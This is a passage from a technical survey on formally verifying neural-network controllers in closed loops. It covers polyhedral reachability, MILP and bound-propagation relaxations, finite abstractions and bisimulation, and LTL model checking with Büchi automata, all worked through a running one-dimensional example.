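Most patterns are impossible, so testing them all would be wasteful. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) describes an algorithm that starts from one observation, finds its affine piece, and removes the redundant inequalities. Each remaining inequality marks a boundary with a neighbouring piece, so the algorithm crosses it and repeats until it finds no new pieces. In the running example, the algorithm starts at y = 0, finds the piece from −0.5 to 0.5, and then finds one neighbour on each side, without ever considering the fourth, impossible pattern.

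The number of polytopes can multiply at every step. If each one produces four pieces, ten steps produce 4¹⁰, or just over a million. Xiang and colleagues therefore replace the union of the pieces at each step with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. This leaves one polytope per step but adds states that may be unreachable. In their example, a small random network controls a two-dimensional system. The hulls stayed outside the unsafe region for 5 steps, which proves the system safe for that long. Over 10 steps they overlapped the unsafe region, but none of 400 simulated runs entered it, so it remains unknown whether the system is safe over 10 steps.

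An abstraction with fixed cells also limits this growth. The program computes the pieces for one step, records which cells they touch, and discards them, so the next step starts again from whole cells. Exact enumeration can therefore be practical for a single step even when it is infeasible over a long horizon.

### Relaxing the network

A MILP solver usually avoids listing all the patterns by using branch and bound. It first lets each s take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program that is fast to solve and whose optimum is a valid but possibly loose bound. If the bound is too loose, the solver picks one s, fixes it at 0 in one subproblem and at 1 in another, solves both, and discards any branch that cannot contain the optimum. In the worst case it still needs exponentially many branches. If the solver runs out of time, its current upper bound on ρ(δ) is safe to use for the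 polytope, but the best solution found so far is not, because a higher one may exist.

In the running example, the relaxed problem gives the correct maximum of 0.9, but its minimum is about 0.329 instead of 0.4. The relaxation allows z to be as high as

(0.6/0.7)(v + 0.1).

At x = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the true value of z is 0.1, but this formula allows 0.171. Loose bounds on v make the relaxation much weaker. With M = 100 in place of the tight bounds −0.1 and 0.6, the relaxed minimum would be −49.55. Branching on s gives the exact answer in either case, but a network with a hundred unstable neurons may need very many branches.

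*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that the encoding needs only one 0/1 variable and a few inequalities per neuron, but its relaxation is often weak. According to *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018), even with the best bounds on v, the relaxation is as tight as possible only for a neuron with a single input. With several inputs, it is looser than necessary because it uses only the range of v and ignores which inputs produce each value. This makes it loose in the running example, where the neuron's input depends on both x and d. *Polyhedral Enclosures* notes that a stronger encoding exists but needs exponentially many inequalities, so it is practical only if the solver adds them as needed. The paper also tightens the bounds on v by propagating linear functions through the network instead of intervals.

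Everett and colleagues do without 0/1 variables altogether. They bracket the policy between two affine functions of the observation. For the cell from 0.5 to 1, one valid pair is

−(6/7)(y − 0.4) ≤ π(y) ≤ −(y − 0.5).

Substituting these into the dynamics leaves one linear program per face of the polytope. For each face, the sign of the action's effect determines which of the two functions to use. The result is again the interval from about 0.329 to 0.9. This is looser than the MILP but avoids the false alarm, because the bounds on the action still depend on y, and therefore on x.

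The computed highest successor depends on which upper line is used. The constant 0 is also a valid upper bound on π(y), but it gives the false value of 1.3 again. More generally, the upper line −α(y − 0.5), with α between 0 and 1, gives a highest successor of 1.3 − 0.4α.

The methods compare as follows for a ReLU policy in a linear environment:

| Method | What it computes | Cell from 0.5 to 1 | Main cost |
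|---|---|---|---|
| Enumerate all affine pieces | Exact set, as a union of polytopes | 0.4 to 0.9 | One polytope per non-empty piece, multiplying over steps |
| Convex hull of the pieces | Overapproximation, one polytope | 0.4 to 0.9 | All the pieces, plus the hull |
| MILP for each template direction | Exact maxima, but the polytope may contain extra states | 0.4 to 0.9 | Exponential in the number of unstable neurons, in the worst case |
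| Affine bounds on the policy | Overapproximation | 0.329 to 0.9 | One linear program per direction |
| Policy and environment bounded separately | Overapproximation without the state–action link | −0.1 to 1.3 | Interval arithmetic only |

A box can be the output of any of these methods, since it is simply the template with 2n directions.

### Nonlinear dynamics

If f contains products, sines or other nonlinear terms, it cannot be encoded directly in a MILP. Bacci and colleagues replace the nonlinear equations with a table and keep the linear ones exact. They divide the range of the relevant variables into a grid and use interval arithmetic to compute a range of outputs for each cell. A 0/1 variable for each table entry ensures that only one entry applies at a time.

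For example, a table for x² with x between 0 and 1 might use four intervals of equal width. Its last entry gives the bounds 0.5625 and 1 on x² when x is between 0.75 and 1. These bounds are correct, but they allow x = 0.75 together with x² = 1, because each entry ignores how x² depends on x within the interval. Halving the width of the intervals roughly halves the error, but with ten intervals per variable, three nonlinear variables that appear together already need a table of 1,000 entries.

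*Polyhedral Enclosures* uses sloping bounds instead of flat ones. On the interval from 0.75 to 1, x² lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints and above its tangent at the midpoint:

1.75x − 0.765625 ≤ x² ≤ 1.75x − 0.75.

The band between the lines is about 0.016 high, while the table entry is 0.4375 high. Halving the interval cuts the band's height to a quarter.

To bound a function of several variables, the paper combines one-dimensional bounds like these over a common grid. It divides the grid into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and stores a lower and an upper value at each corner. Inside a simplex, the bounds are weighted averages of the corner values, and 0/1 variables select the simplex that contains the current state. A basic encoding needs one such variable per simplex, but a more compact one needs only ⌈log₂ m⌉ variables for m simplices,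 or 10 variables for 1,000 simplices.

To bound a sum of functions, the program adds their bounds at each grid point. Products are harder, such as speed times the cosine of the heading. For these, the method takes constant bounds on both factors over each grid cell, multiplies them by interval arithmetic, and keeps the weakest result from the cells that meet at each grid point. This loses some of the precision of the sloping bounds. McCormick envelopes, which are linear inequalities for products of two variables, can recover part of it.

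This method uses polyhedra to enclose the graph of the dynamics, but it still reports sets of states as boxes, which it finds by minimising and maximising each coordinate. Replacing the state set with a box after every step adds error. The method can avoid this by encoding several steps in one MILP, though the MILP then grows with the number of steps.

The encoding also works backward. Constraining x' to a target set and maximising ⟨δ, x⟩ gives a polytope that contains the backward set, meaning all states from which the system may reach the target in one step. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* encloses backward sets in polyhedra and combines this with forward analysis. It also computes inner approximations, which contain only states in the backward set.

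### Why mapping the corners is not enough

Under an affine map, the set of successors of a polytope is the convex hull of the successors of its corners, because each point of the polytope is a weighted average of the corners and the map sends it to the same weighted average of their successors.

For a nonlinear map, the hull of the mapped corners can miss reachable states. For example, the vehicle model of Peper and colleagues moves 2.5 units per step in the direction of its heading. Suppose a cell contains headings from −0.3 to 0.3 radians. At the corners, the vehicle advances 2.5 × cos(0.3) ≈ 2.388 units along the first axis, but with a heading of 0 it advances 2.5 units. The hull misses this state, so an abstraction built from it could lack a real transition, and model checking could then prove a false claim.

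Enlarging the hull by a bound on the error fixes this. If the second derivative of a function is at most K in magnitude on an interval of width h, the function differs from the straight line between its endpoints by at most Kh²/8. Here K is 2.5 and h is 0.6, so the bound is 0.1125. Enlarging the hull of next positions by this amount along both axes covers the missing 0.112.

For boxes under nonlinear dynamics, Peper and colleagues describe two corrections of this kind, one based on how much the map can stretch distances and the other on the remainder of a Taylor approximation. Their formula for the tighter polytope has 2ⁿ coefficients, as many as a box has corners, but it has no error term, so an implementation that maps only the corners has to add one.

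A ReLU policy makes the closed loop nonlinear even if the environment is linear, so the warning applies there too. In the running example without noise, the corners happen to be enough because the next state always rises with x. A policy that reacted more strongly could make the next state fall over part of the range, for instance by sending x = 0.7 to a lower state than either x = 0.5 or x = 1.

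### Branch and bound on the whole loop

MILP encodings become slow for large networks. *Closing the Loop* keeps the polyhedral enclosures but replaces the MILP with a technique for verifying stand-alone networks that propagates affine bounds through a graph of operations. The graph contains both the policy and the dynamics, so the bounds retain the link between state and action.

To fit an enclosure into this graph, the method bounds it by one affine function below and one above. Any slope a is valid for the lower function if the offset is the smallest value of L(p) − ⟨a, p⟩ over the grid points p, where L(p) is the stored lower bound. The program can therefore adjust the slopes to tighten the final bound without making it invalid. It adjusts the slopes at the ReLU neurons in the same way. In the running example, raising α from 0 to 1 would lower the bound from 1.3 to 0.9.

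If the bounds are still too loose, the algorithm splits the problem. It can split a neuron's input range at zero, so that the neuron is on in one subproblem and off in the other, or split the range of a state variable, which tightens every enclosure that depends on it. It estimates the benefit of each split from the gradient of the bound and makes the split with the largest estimated benefit.

In the running example, splitting the neuron gives a tighter bound than splitting the cell. Before any split, the lower bound on the next state is 0.329. Splitting the cell at x = 0.75 raises it only to 0.344, because the neuron remains unstable in the left half. Splitting the neuron gives a lower bound of 0.4 when it is on and 0.5 when it is off, so the overall bound is 0.4, which is exact.

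A neuron split has a complication of its own. In the subproblem with the neuron off, the next state is 1.2x + w, and maximising this over the whole cell gives 1.3 again. The subproblem includes only states and readings with x + d ≤ 0.5, but plain bound propagation ignores that condition. A refinement called β-CROWN brings it back by adding a non-negative multiple β of the slack to the objective:

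1.2x + w + β(0.5 − x − d).

The added term is at least zero wherever the condition holds, so the maximum over the whole cell is still an upper bound. With β = 1.2, the terms in x cancel and the maximum is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.12 = 0.82, the exact value for that case.

The subproblems can run in parallel on GPUs, and the method also accepts policies with activation functions other than ReLU. Like *Polyhedral Enclosures*, it returns boxes, which fit poorly when the dynamics rotate the set of states, as with a turning vehicle. The algorithm then needs more splits to compensate.

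## Building a finite set of polytope states and why its proofs carry over

A successor computation handles one polytope at a time. To get a finite transition system, one also has to choose the polytopes. One can either divide the whole region of interest in advance or start from the initial states and add polytopes only where runs can go.

### Dividing the region in advance

In the running example, cut the interval from −1 to 1 into four cells of width 0.5, with neighbouring cells sharing their endpoint. A fifth cell, Out, contains everything else. Then compute the successor set of each cell and draw an edge to every cell that this set touches:

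| Cell | States | Successor set | Edges to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 to −0.5 | −0.9 to −0.4 | A, B |
| B | −0.5 to 0 | −0.7 to 0.1 | A, B, C |
| C | 0 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 | B, C, D |
| D | 0.5 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.9 | C, D |

The cells form a chain, A ↔ B ↔ C ↔ D, and each cell also has an edge to itself. Runs start in B or C. None of the four cells has an edge to Out, so no path reaches it, and x always stays between −1 and 1 under any allowed noise. The hand calculation gave a tighter limit of 0.875, but these cells are too wide to establish it.

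Yordanov and Belta (2010), in *Formal Analysis of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*, give their version of the Out cell only a self-loop. This is harmless there because they count every run that leaves the region as a failure. If the requirement allows runs to leave and return, a lone self-loop omits real behaviour, and a model checker would give a false proof that no run ever comes back. Out then needs edges to every cell that an outside state might reach, or to all cells.

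In higher dimensions, the simplest division is a uniform grid. Peper and colleagues cut each of their vehicle's three state variables (two coordinates and a heading) into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 cells. This construction always terminates if the region is bounded. It needs one successor computation per cell, and n cells have at most n² edges. However, it wastes computation on cells that no run visits.

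### Growing polytopes from the initial set

Bacci and colleagues start from the set of initial states, X₀. Each later set Xₜ₊₁ is a finite union of template polyhedra that contains every successor of the states in Xₜ. The program stops with a proof once some Xₖ lies inside the union of the earlier sets and none of the sets contains an unsafe state, because no run can then leave the union. If one of the sets contains an unsafe state, the program stops without a verdict, because overapproximation may have added that state.

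This procedure may run for ever, even on a safe system. With exact successor sets, it does so on the running example. The sets are intervals centred on zero, with upper ends at

0.5, 0.7, 0.84, 0.868, 0.8736, …

From 0.7 on, each step closes four fifths of the remaining gap to 0.875, so the sequence never reaches 0.875 and each new interval extends slightly beyond all the earlier ones. On a computer, the gap would become smaller than the rounding error after about two dozen steps, but a proof should not depend on rounding.

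Less precise sets solve the problem, as long as they are loose enough to stop growing but not so loose that they include unsafe states. Suppose the program rounds every interval outward to the next multiple of 0.05. The upper ends become 0.5, 0.7, 0.85, 0.9 and then 0.9 again, so the last interval lies inside the one before it and the proof is complete. Rounding to multiples of 0.4 would be too coarse, because it would turn 0.86 into 1.2 and raise a false alarm.

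Cruise control runs into the same difficulty because both cars keep moving forward, so the octagons move along the road with them and never fall inside the earlier ones. The custom template of Bacci and colleagues avoids this by restricting only the speeds, the acceleration and the gap, all of which can return to earlier values. For the same reason, their template for cart-pole, in which a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, leaves out the cart's position.

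The table below gives their results with a limit of 300 seconds per policy. The last three columns are averages over the successful proofs. In the bouncing-ball problem, the ball loses a tenth of its speed at each bounce, and the policy can hit it downward to keep it bouncing.

| Problem | Template | Proved safe | Steps until the sets stop growing | Polyhedra kept | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
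| Bouncing ball | Boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | Octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact observations | Custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, observation error up to 0.05 | Custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, time step 0.001 s | Custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, time step 0.02 s | Custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

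The lower averages for cruise control with noise cover only the five policies for which the method succeeded, so they do not mean that noise reduces the computation needed for the proofs.

These abstractions are small. The one for cruise control has about 600 polyhedra, whereas a grid with ten intervals in each of the six state dimensions would have a million cells. However, a grid can be reused for other initial states, while the sets must be grown again from each new start. A grid also always produces an abstraction, though perhaps a useless one. Growing the sets is not guaranteed to produce any abstraction, and no method could settle every case, because unbounded safety is undecidable in general.

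Bacci and colleagues need only the union of the polyhedra, because they prove only safety. For other LTL requirements, the program also has to record an edge from each polyhedron to every polyhedron computed from it. If a new polyhedron falls inside earlier ones, the program can discard it and draw edges to all the earlier ones it touches.

### Why a proof on the cells covers every real run

Peper and colleagues define a conservative abstraction by three conditions. To extend these to noise, the successor set F(P) has to cover all allowed values of c and d:

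1. Every state of the real system lies in at least one cell.
2. Every initial state lies in at least one cell marked as initial.
3. For every cell P, each state in F(P) lies in some cell to which P has an edge.

For every real run x₀, x₁, x₂, … under any allowed noise, there is a path of cells P₀, P₁, P₂, … with xₜ in Pₜ at every step. The proof is by induction.

*Start.* By condition 2, x₀ lies in some initial cell. Call it P₀.

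For the inductive step, suppose the path has reached Pₜ and xₜ lies in Pₜ. The next state xₜ₊₁ belongs to F(xₜ), which is a subset of F(Pₜ). By condition 3, xₜ₊₁ therefore lies in some cell Pₜ₊₁ to which Pₜ has an edge.

Repeating the step forever gives an infinite path. Suppose also that each basic fact in the requirement, such as "x is at most 1", has the same truth value everywhere in a cell. The same basic facts then hold at each step of the run and its path, so the run satisfies an LTL formula exactly when the path does. If all paths from initial cells satisfy the formula, every real run does too.

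The proof accounts for noise only through the statement that xₜ₊₁ belongs to F(xₜ), and it never uses condition 1 directly. The cells only have to cover the states that runs can reach, so growing polytopes from the initial set is sound even though they leave most of the state space uncovered.

Condition 3 is easy to break. Peper and colleagues also describe building the edges by simulation, which draws random states and records the cell each one moves to. This can miss a real transition, so they attach a statistical certificate. In their example, with 10,000 samples on the 1,000-cell grid, they have 95% confidence that the unseen transitions have a total probability below 0.1 under uniform sampling. The certificate therefore covers any transition with a probability of at least 0.1. But each cell fills a thousandth of the state space, so no transition out of a single cell can have a probability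 above 0.001, and the certificate cannot guarantee that any particular one was sampled. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 would take at least 85 million samples by the same formula. A sampled abstraction may be useful for finding faults, but the induction does not apply to it.

A requirement can hold for every real run and still fail on the abstraction, so the converse of the result is false. In the running example, one such requirement is that the state is never in B two steps after a visit to D. From D, the state moves to somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, and one step later it is still at least 0.38, so every real run meets the requirement. But the abstraction has edges from D to C and from C to B, so it contains the path C, D, C, B, which violates the requirement.

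Each edge on that path is real, since some state in D moves into C and some state in C moves into B. But the states that arrive from D lie between 0.4 and 0.5, while only states in C below 1/12 can go on to B. The abstraction allows the path because it does not record where in C the state is. The successor sets are already exact, so computing them more accurately would not help.

### When a finite abstraction is exact

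An abstraction adds no false behaviour if, whenever one state in a cell can move to some cell Q, every other state in that cell can too. A division with this property, and with the same basic facts true throughout each cell, is a bisimulation. Every path of cells then corresponds to a real run, so a failed check means a real violation.

In the running example, C breaks this rule. Its states below 1/12 may move to B or C, those between 1/12 and 1/3 only to C, and those above 1/3 to C or D. The bisimulation algorithm would split C at these two points, split every other cell whose states have different options, and repeat with the new cells. If the algorithm stops, the resulting abstraction is exact.

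Here it cannot stop with finitely many intervals. Suppose two cells meet at a point b close to zero. The lowest successor of a state x near zero is 1.2x − 0.1, so states just below (b + 0.1)/1.2 can reach the cell under b, while states just above that point cannot. An exact division therefore needs another boundary at (b + 0.1)/1.2 and, by the same argument for the highest successor, one at (b − 0.1)/1.2. Starting from the boundary at 0 and using the two formulas in turn gives

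1/12, −1/72, 31/432, −61/2592, …

These fractions are in lowest terms, and each denominator is six times the previous one. No boundary repeats, so the list is infinite.

Exact finite abstractions exist for some stable systems. *Formal Abstraction of Linear Systems via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions* (Ding, Lazar and Belta, 2012) treats stable linear systems x' = Ax without noise. It uses a function V that falls to at most ρ times its previous value at every step, for a fixed ρ < 1. For any Γ, the states with V(x) ≤ Γ form a polytope. Repeatedly increasing Γ by a factor of 1/ρ gives nested polytopes, with a ring-shaped region between each one and the next.

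Every step takes the state to a slice further in. The algorithm therefore works outward from the smallest polytope, which counts as a single cell. When it reaches a slice, it has already divided everything inside, so it only has to split the slice according to which inner cell each state moves to. The algorithm terminates because the number of slices is finite. In a two-dimensional example with ρ = 0.94 and 11 slices, it produced 320 cells in three minutes on a 2011 laptop. The result does not cover behavior inside the smallest polytope, which must have positive size.

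*Finite Bisimulations for Switched Linear Systems* (Aydin Gol, Ding and colleagues, 2012) extends the method to systems that may use a different matrix at each step, provided that one function V shrinks under all of them. An arbitrary choice of matrix is a form of nondeterminism. With two matrices and the same slices, the example grew from 320 cells to 9,677.

The termination argument requires only that the state keep moving inward. It would also hold under bounded noise if the innermost polytope were large enough that noise could not prevent this movement anywhere outside it. The running example does not meet this condition with any small innermost cell, because its dynamics push the state away from zero until the policy starts to act.

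Yordanov and Belta study piecewise affine systems, in which each polytope of states has its own affine map. These systems are the closest to neural policies, since a ReLU policy with exact observations in a linear environment forms one. Observation noise complicates this because the policy's active piece then depends on the noisy observation x + d, not on the state x alone. Bounded process noise fits their model, which allows the constants in each map, and even the matrices, to vary within polytopes.

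Piecewise affine systems have no finite bisimulation in general. Uncertainty also increases the number of pieces that an exact split can require. If a cell has edges to n others and each state has one successor, splitting the cell by destination gives at most n pieces. If states can have several successors, the pieces correspond to sets of destinations, of which there can be nearly 2ⁿ.

Yordanov and Belta therefore accept a partial answer. They look for the initial states from which all runs satisfy an LTL formula, splitting only cells whose status is undecided, down to a minimum size. The procedure always ends, and all runs from the states it reports are guaranteed to satisfy the formula, though it may miss other such states. They applied it to models of small gene networks. In one network, two genes suppress each other until only one remains active. Finding the starting concentrations that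 lead to each outcome took under 20 seconds with fixed parameters and under 10 minutes with uncertain ones. For a three-gene oscillator, they checked in under 20 minutes that one protein's concentration keeps returning to high levels, which is a requirement on infinite runs. They warn that the method does not suit high-dimensional systems.

An abstraction can also give the right answer for one formula without being a bisimulation. Yordanov, Tůmová and colleagues (2010), in *Formal Analysis of Piecewise Affine Systems through Formula-Guided Refinement*, give the example of a cell from which some states move to cell 2 and others to cell 3. This difference does not matter for the formula "the next cell is 2 or 3". Their algorithm aims for this weaker goal and splits cells only where it affects the formula. It assumes that each state has one successor, and Yordanov, Černá and colleagues add bounded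 process noise in a journal article with the same title. In the running example, the safety requirement needs no splitting at all, because the successor set of a single cell from −1 to 1 runs from −0.9 to 0.9.

### A LiDAR-guided robot among obstacles

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) is an early work that applies a fixed division to a neural policy. A robot with linear dynamics moves in a flat workspace with polygonal obstacles. Its LiDAR scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of N laser beams, and a ReLU network turns the readings into a control input. The aim is to find starting states from which the robot never hits an obstacle or a wall.

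The first difficulty is the observation function g, because a small change in the robot's position can make a LiDAR beam jump from one obstacle to another. While a beam hits the same straight edge, though, its reading is an affine function of the robot's position. Sun and colleagues draw a line from every corner, in the direction opposite to each beam, until it meets an obstacle or wall. These lines mark where a beam switches edges, so the whole LiDAR image is affine in the position within each region they enclose. This works only if the scanner keeps a fixed heading. A grid over the remaining state variables, such as velocity, completes the cells.

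| Corners | Laser beams | Regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 111 | 0.015 s |
| 8 | 118 | 17,237 | 5.5 s |
| 12 | 298 | 142,487 | 87 s |

In the paper's measurements, the number of regions grows slightly less than quadratically as the number of beams increases from 8 to 118, which is slower than the exponential growth the paper warns of. The measured growth fits the geometry, since n line segments can cross at most n(n − 1)/2 times.

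The algorithm starts with a transition between every pair of cells and deletes the transitions it can prove impossible. This is safe because an unfinished check leaves the transition in place. The algorithm first tests each cell against groups of other cells, so it can delete many transitions with one proof.

The solver, SATEX, divides each check into a logical part and a numerical part. A Boolean solver assigns each neuron to be on or off. A convex solver then looks for a robot position and a successor that fit this pattern, the LiDAR image and the dynamics. If there are none, it returns a small set of constraints that cannot all hold together, which also rules out many other patterns. The encoding needs no large constant M, unlike the MILP of Bacci and colleagues.

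Sun and colleagues also search each region in advance for impossible patterns. For a network with 32 neurons, only 11 of the 4.3 billion conceivable patterns could occur in the region they examined. With one hidden layer and 82 neurons in total, this preparation cut the time for a later transition check from 50 seconds to 0.5 seconds. With 102 neurons, it cut the time from more than an hour to 7 seconds.

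The preparation is slow for deep networks. It took just under four minutes for 202 neurons in one hidden layer, but about three and a half hours for 62 neurons in three layers.

Once the edges are known, the algorithm marks every cell that contains an obstacle or a wall as unsafe. It then marks every cell with an edge to an unsafe cell, and repeats this step until it finds no new ones. This always ends because the number of cells is finite. A robot that starts in any of the remaining cells can never collide.

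The experiments time these stages separately and do not report a safe set for a complete robot. Computing one could be hard because of the number of pairs to check. At half a second per check, the 12,321 pairs among 111 regions would take under two hours, but the 20 billion pairs among 142,487 regions would take more than 300 years, even before dividing the velocities. Testing cells in groups reduces this time by an amount that depends on the workspace.

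Sun and colleagues assume perfect LiDAR readings and leave sensor errors to future work. A bounded error in a measured distance should fit their encoding, because it changes the network's input linearly when the beam's angle is fixed. An error in the angle would be harder to include, since the regions are built for exact angles.

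## Checking the finite system against temporal-logic formulas

An LTL requirement is about real states, but the finite system has only cells and edges, so each cell needs labels for the predicates (basic facts) in the requirement before a model checker can run.

### Labels for cells that satisfy a predicate in part

In the running example, the predicate "x is at least 0.6" is false everywhere in cells A, B and C, which together cover −1 to 0.5. The fourth cell, D, covers 0.5 to 1, so the predicate is true for some of its states, such as 0.7, and false for others, such as 0.55.

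Neither "true" nor "false" is a safe label for D. If an engineer labels D false, no reachable cell is labelled true, so the checker wrongly concludes that x always stays below 0.6. A run that starts at 0.5, with an exact reading and w = 0.1, reaches 0.7 in one step. If the engineer labelled D true and runs could start anywhere in D, the checker would wrongly conclude that x is at least 0.6 at step 0, although some runs would start at 0.55.

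The remedy is to label the predicate and its negation separately. First, rewrite the formula so that "not" appears only directly in front of predicates, using these equivalences:

not G φ = F (not φ)

not F φ = G (not φ)

not X φ = X (not φ)

not (φ U ψ) = (not φ) R (not ψ)

The formula a R b, where R is the "release" operator, requires b to hold up to and including the first step at which a holds, or forever if a never holds. Kupferman notes in *Automata Theory and Model Checking* that the rewriting does not make the formula substantially longer.

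A predicate or a negated predicate counts as true in a cell only if it holds at every state in the cell. In cell D, neither "x ≥ 0.6" nor "not x ≥ 0.6" counts as true.

This rule extends the earlier soundness proof, which assumed that each predicate has a single truth value throughout a cell. Every real run still has a matching path of cells. Whatever counts as true in a cell on that path is true of the real state inside it, though the real state may satisfy more. With only "and", "or" and the temporal operators left, making more parts of a formula true can never make the formula false. So if the path satisfies the formula, the real run does too. A "not" in front of a larger subformula would break this argument, which is why the rewriting comes first.

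Peper and colleagues state the same rule with two labels. A cell has the label must-p if all its states satisfy p, and may-p if at least one does. In the rewritten formula, p becomes must-p, and "not p" becomes "not may-p", which means that no state in the cell satisfies p.

The rule makes requirements harder to meet. In the vehicle example, the goal is to come within 8 units of a point, and a grid with ten intervals per variable gives position cells of 5 by 4 units. Only four of these cells lie entirely inside the goal circle. They cover 80 of its 201 square units, so arriving in the other 60% does not count. Even a formula that is always true can fail under the rule. "Either x ≥ 0.6 or not x ≥ 0.6" fails in cell D because neither half holds throughout the cell.

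Placing a cell boundary at 0.6 would remove the problem in the running example. Polytopes cannot match a circle exactly, but smaller cells reduce the loss.

The boundaries of a region may also be hard to compute. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, use a neural network to compress a high-dimensional state into a few numbers and build the cells in the compressed space. One of their test systems has 26 dimensions and a neural controller. They bound the compressed image of each region with a smaller set inside it and a larger set around it. For the labels to be sound, the smaller set must be used for a goal and the larger set for an unsafe region.

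### Turning the requirement into an automaton

To check whether every path from an initial cell satisfies the formula, the checker negates the formula and searches for a path that satisfies the negation.

The labelling rule has to be applied before this negation. Suppose the requirement is "x always stays below 0.6", or G (not x ≥ 0.6). Under the rule, the requirement fails in any cell that contains a state with x ≥ 0.6, so a violating path is one that reaches such a cell, such as D. If a program negates the formula first, it gets F (x ≥ 0.6), and applying the rule then makes it search for a cell in which every state satisfies x ≥ 0.6. None of the cells A to D meets that condition, so the program reports a false proof.

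The checker translates the negated formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences. Starting from an initial state, the automaton reads the labels of one cell at each step and moves to a state that its transition table allows. Some states are marked as accepting, and the automaton accepts a sequence if at least one allowed series of moves visits an accepting state infinitely often. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, compares the accepting states to a green light that has to come on infinitely many times.

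Vardi gives a two-state automaton for F G p, the formula that p holds forever from some step on. State 0 is initial and state 1 is accepting:

| State | If p holds | If p does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay in 0 or move to 1 | Stay in 0 |
| 1 | Stay in 1 | No move |

An accepting run has to move to state 1 at some point and can stay there only as long as p holds. The choice in state 0 is essential, because no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly these sequences. If one did, we could give it steps where p holds until it visits an accepting state, then one step where p fails, and repeat this forever. It would visit accepting states infinitely often and so accept the sequence, which it should reject because p fails infinitely often.

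For general formulas, the translation splits each temporal operator into a condition on the current step and an obligation for the next one. For "until", the split is

p U q = q or (p and X (p U q)).

Each automaton state records a set of subformulas that the rest of the sequence has to satisfy. For a formula such as "p until q", this alone would allow a run to postpone q forever while p keeps holding, but the accepting states exclude such runs. Engineers usually use software to translate formulas into automata. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), for example, uses a program called Spot.

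One could also translate the original formula into an automaton and then construct a second automaton that accepts everything the first rejects. Kupferman advises against this because it adds a second exponential increase in size, whereas negating a formula takes almost no work.

### The product and the search for a loop

The checker next combines the abstraction and the automaton into a product. Each state of the product is a pair (P, s), where P is a cell and s is an automaton state. The product has an edge from (P, s) to (P', s') if the abstraction has an edge from P to P' and the automaton can move from s to s' on reading the labels of P. A pair (P, s) is accepting if s is accepting.

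A violating path exists exactly when the product has a path from an initial pair to an accepting pair that lies on a cycle. Following that cycle forever visits the accepting pair infinitely often. Conversely, a violating path visits accepting pairs infinitely often, and since there are finitely many pairs, it must visit some accepting pair twice. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) calls the combination of a finite path and a cycle a lasso. Planning uses the formula without negating it, and the lasso is a plan that the robot can follow.

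Checking infinite runs therefore requires only a finite search. A standard algorithm groups the pairs into strongly connected components, in which every pair can reach every other, and looks for a reachable component that contains an accepting pair and at least one edge.

Every cell must have at least one outgoing edge, because the search covers only infinite paths. Suppose a program drops the Out cell, and every successor of some cell lies outside the region. That cell then has no outgoing edges, so all paths that reach it end there, and the checker ignores them. The checker could then prove almost anything about runs that leave the region.

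### Why plain safety needs only reachability

For a requirement of the form G p, the violation automaton has two states. It stays in the first until it reads a bad cell, meaning one where p does not count as true, then moves to the second, which is accepting, and remains there. If every cell has an outgoing edge, any path that reaches a bad cell can be continued forever, which completes the lasso. The checker therefore only has to find out whether the abstraction has a path to a bad cell, without searching for cycles.

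Other safety requirements also reduce to reachability, but the search may have to run on the product of the finite system and an automaton. For "the state is never in B two steps after a visit to D", the automaton has to track whether the path was in D one or two steps ago.

For the main requirement of the running example, that x always stays between −1 and 1, Out is the only bad cell. The search for it proceeds as follows:

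| Round | Cells examined | Edges lead to | New cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | B, C |
| 1 | B, C | A, B, C, D | A, D |
| 2 | A, D | A, B, C, D | None |

The search ends after examining ten edges without reaching Out, so the requirement holds.

### A response requirement on the running example

A response requirement has the form "whenever p, eventually q", or G (p implies F q). Let p be "x is above 0.5" and q be "x is between −0.5 and 0.5". Then whenever the state rises above the starting interval, it must eventually return.

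With "not" in front of predicates only, the formula is G (not p or F q). "Not p" holds throughout A, B and C but not D. The predicate q holds throughout B and C but not A or D. A violating path therefore visits D at some step and never enters B or C afterwards. The automaton for such paths resembles the one for F G p:

| State | Reading A | Reading B or C | Reading D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | Stay in 0 | Stay in 0 | Stay in 0 or move to 1 |
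| 1 (accepting) | Stay in 1 | No move | Stay in 1 |

State 1 means that the path has visited D and still has to return. The product has six reachable pairs:

| Pair | Next pairs |
|---|---|
| (A, 0) | (A, 0), (B, 0) |
| (B, 0) | (A, 0), (B, 0), (C, 0) |
| (C, 0) | (B, 0), (C, 0), (D, 0) |
| (D, 0) | (C, 0), (D, 0), (C, 1), (D, 1) |
| (C, 1) | None |
| (D, 1) | (C, 1), (D, 1) |

The pair (C, 1) is a dead end because a path that enters C has returned to the starting interval. But (D, 1) is accepting and has an edge to itself. The checker therefore reports a lasso that starts in C, moves to D and stays there forever.

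This violation is real and occurs even without noise. From x = 0.5, with perfect observations and no disturbance, the state moves to 0.6, 0.62 and 0.624, and approaches 0.625. The policy pushes hard enough to keep x below 1 but not hard enough to bring it back to 0.5. In other cases a cell's self-loop can be a false alarm, so a lasso like this one needs checking against the real dynamics.

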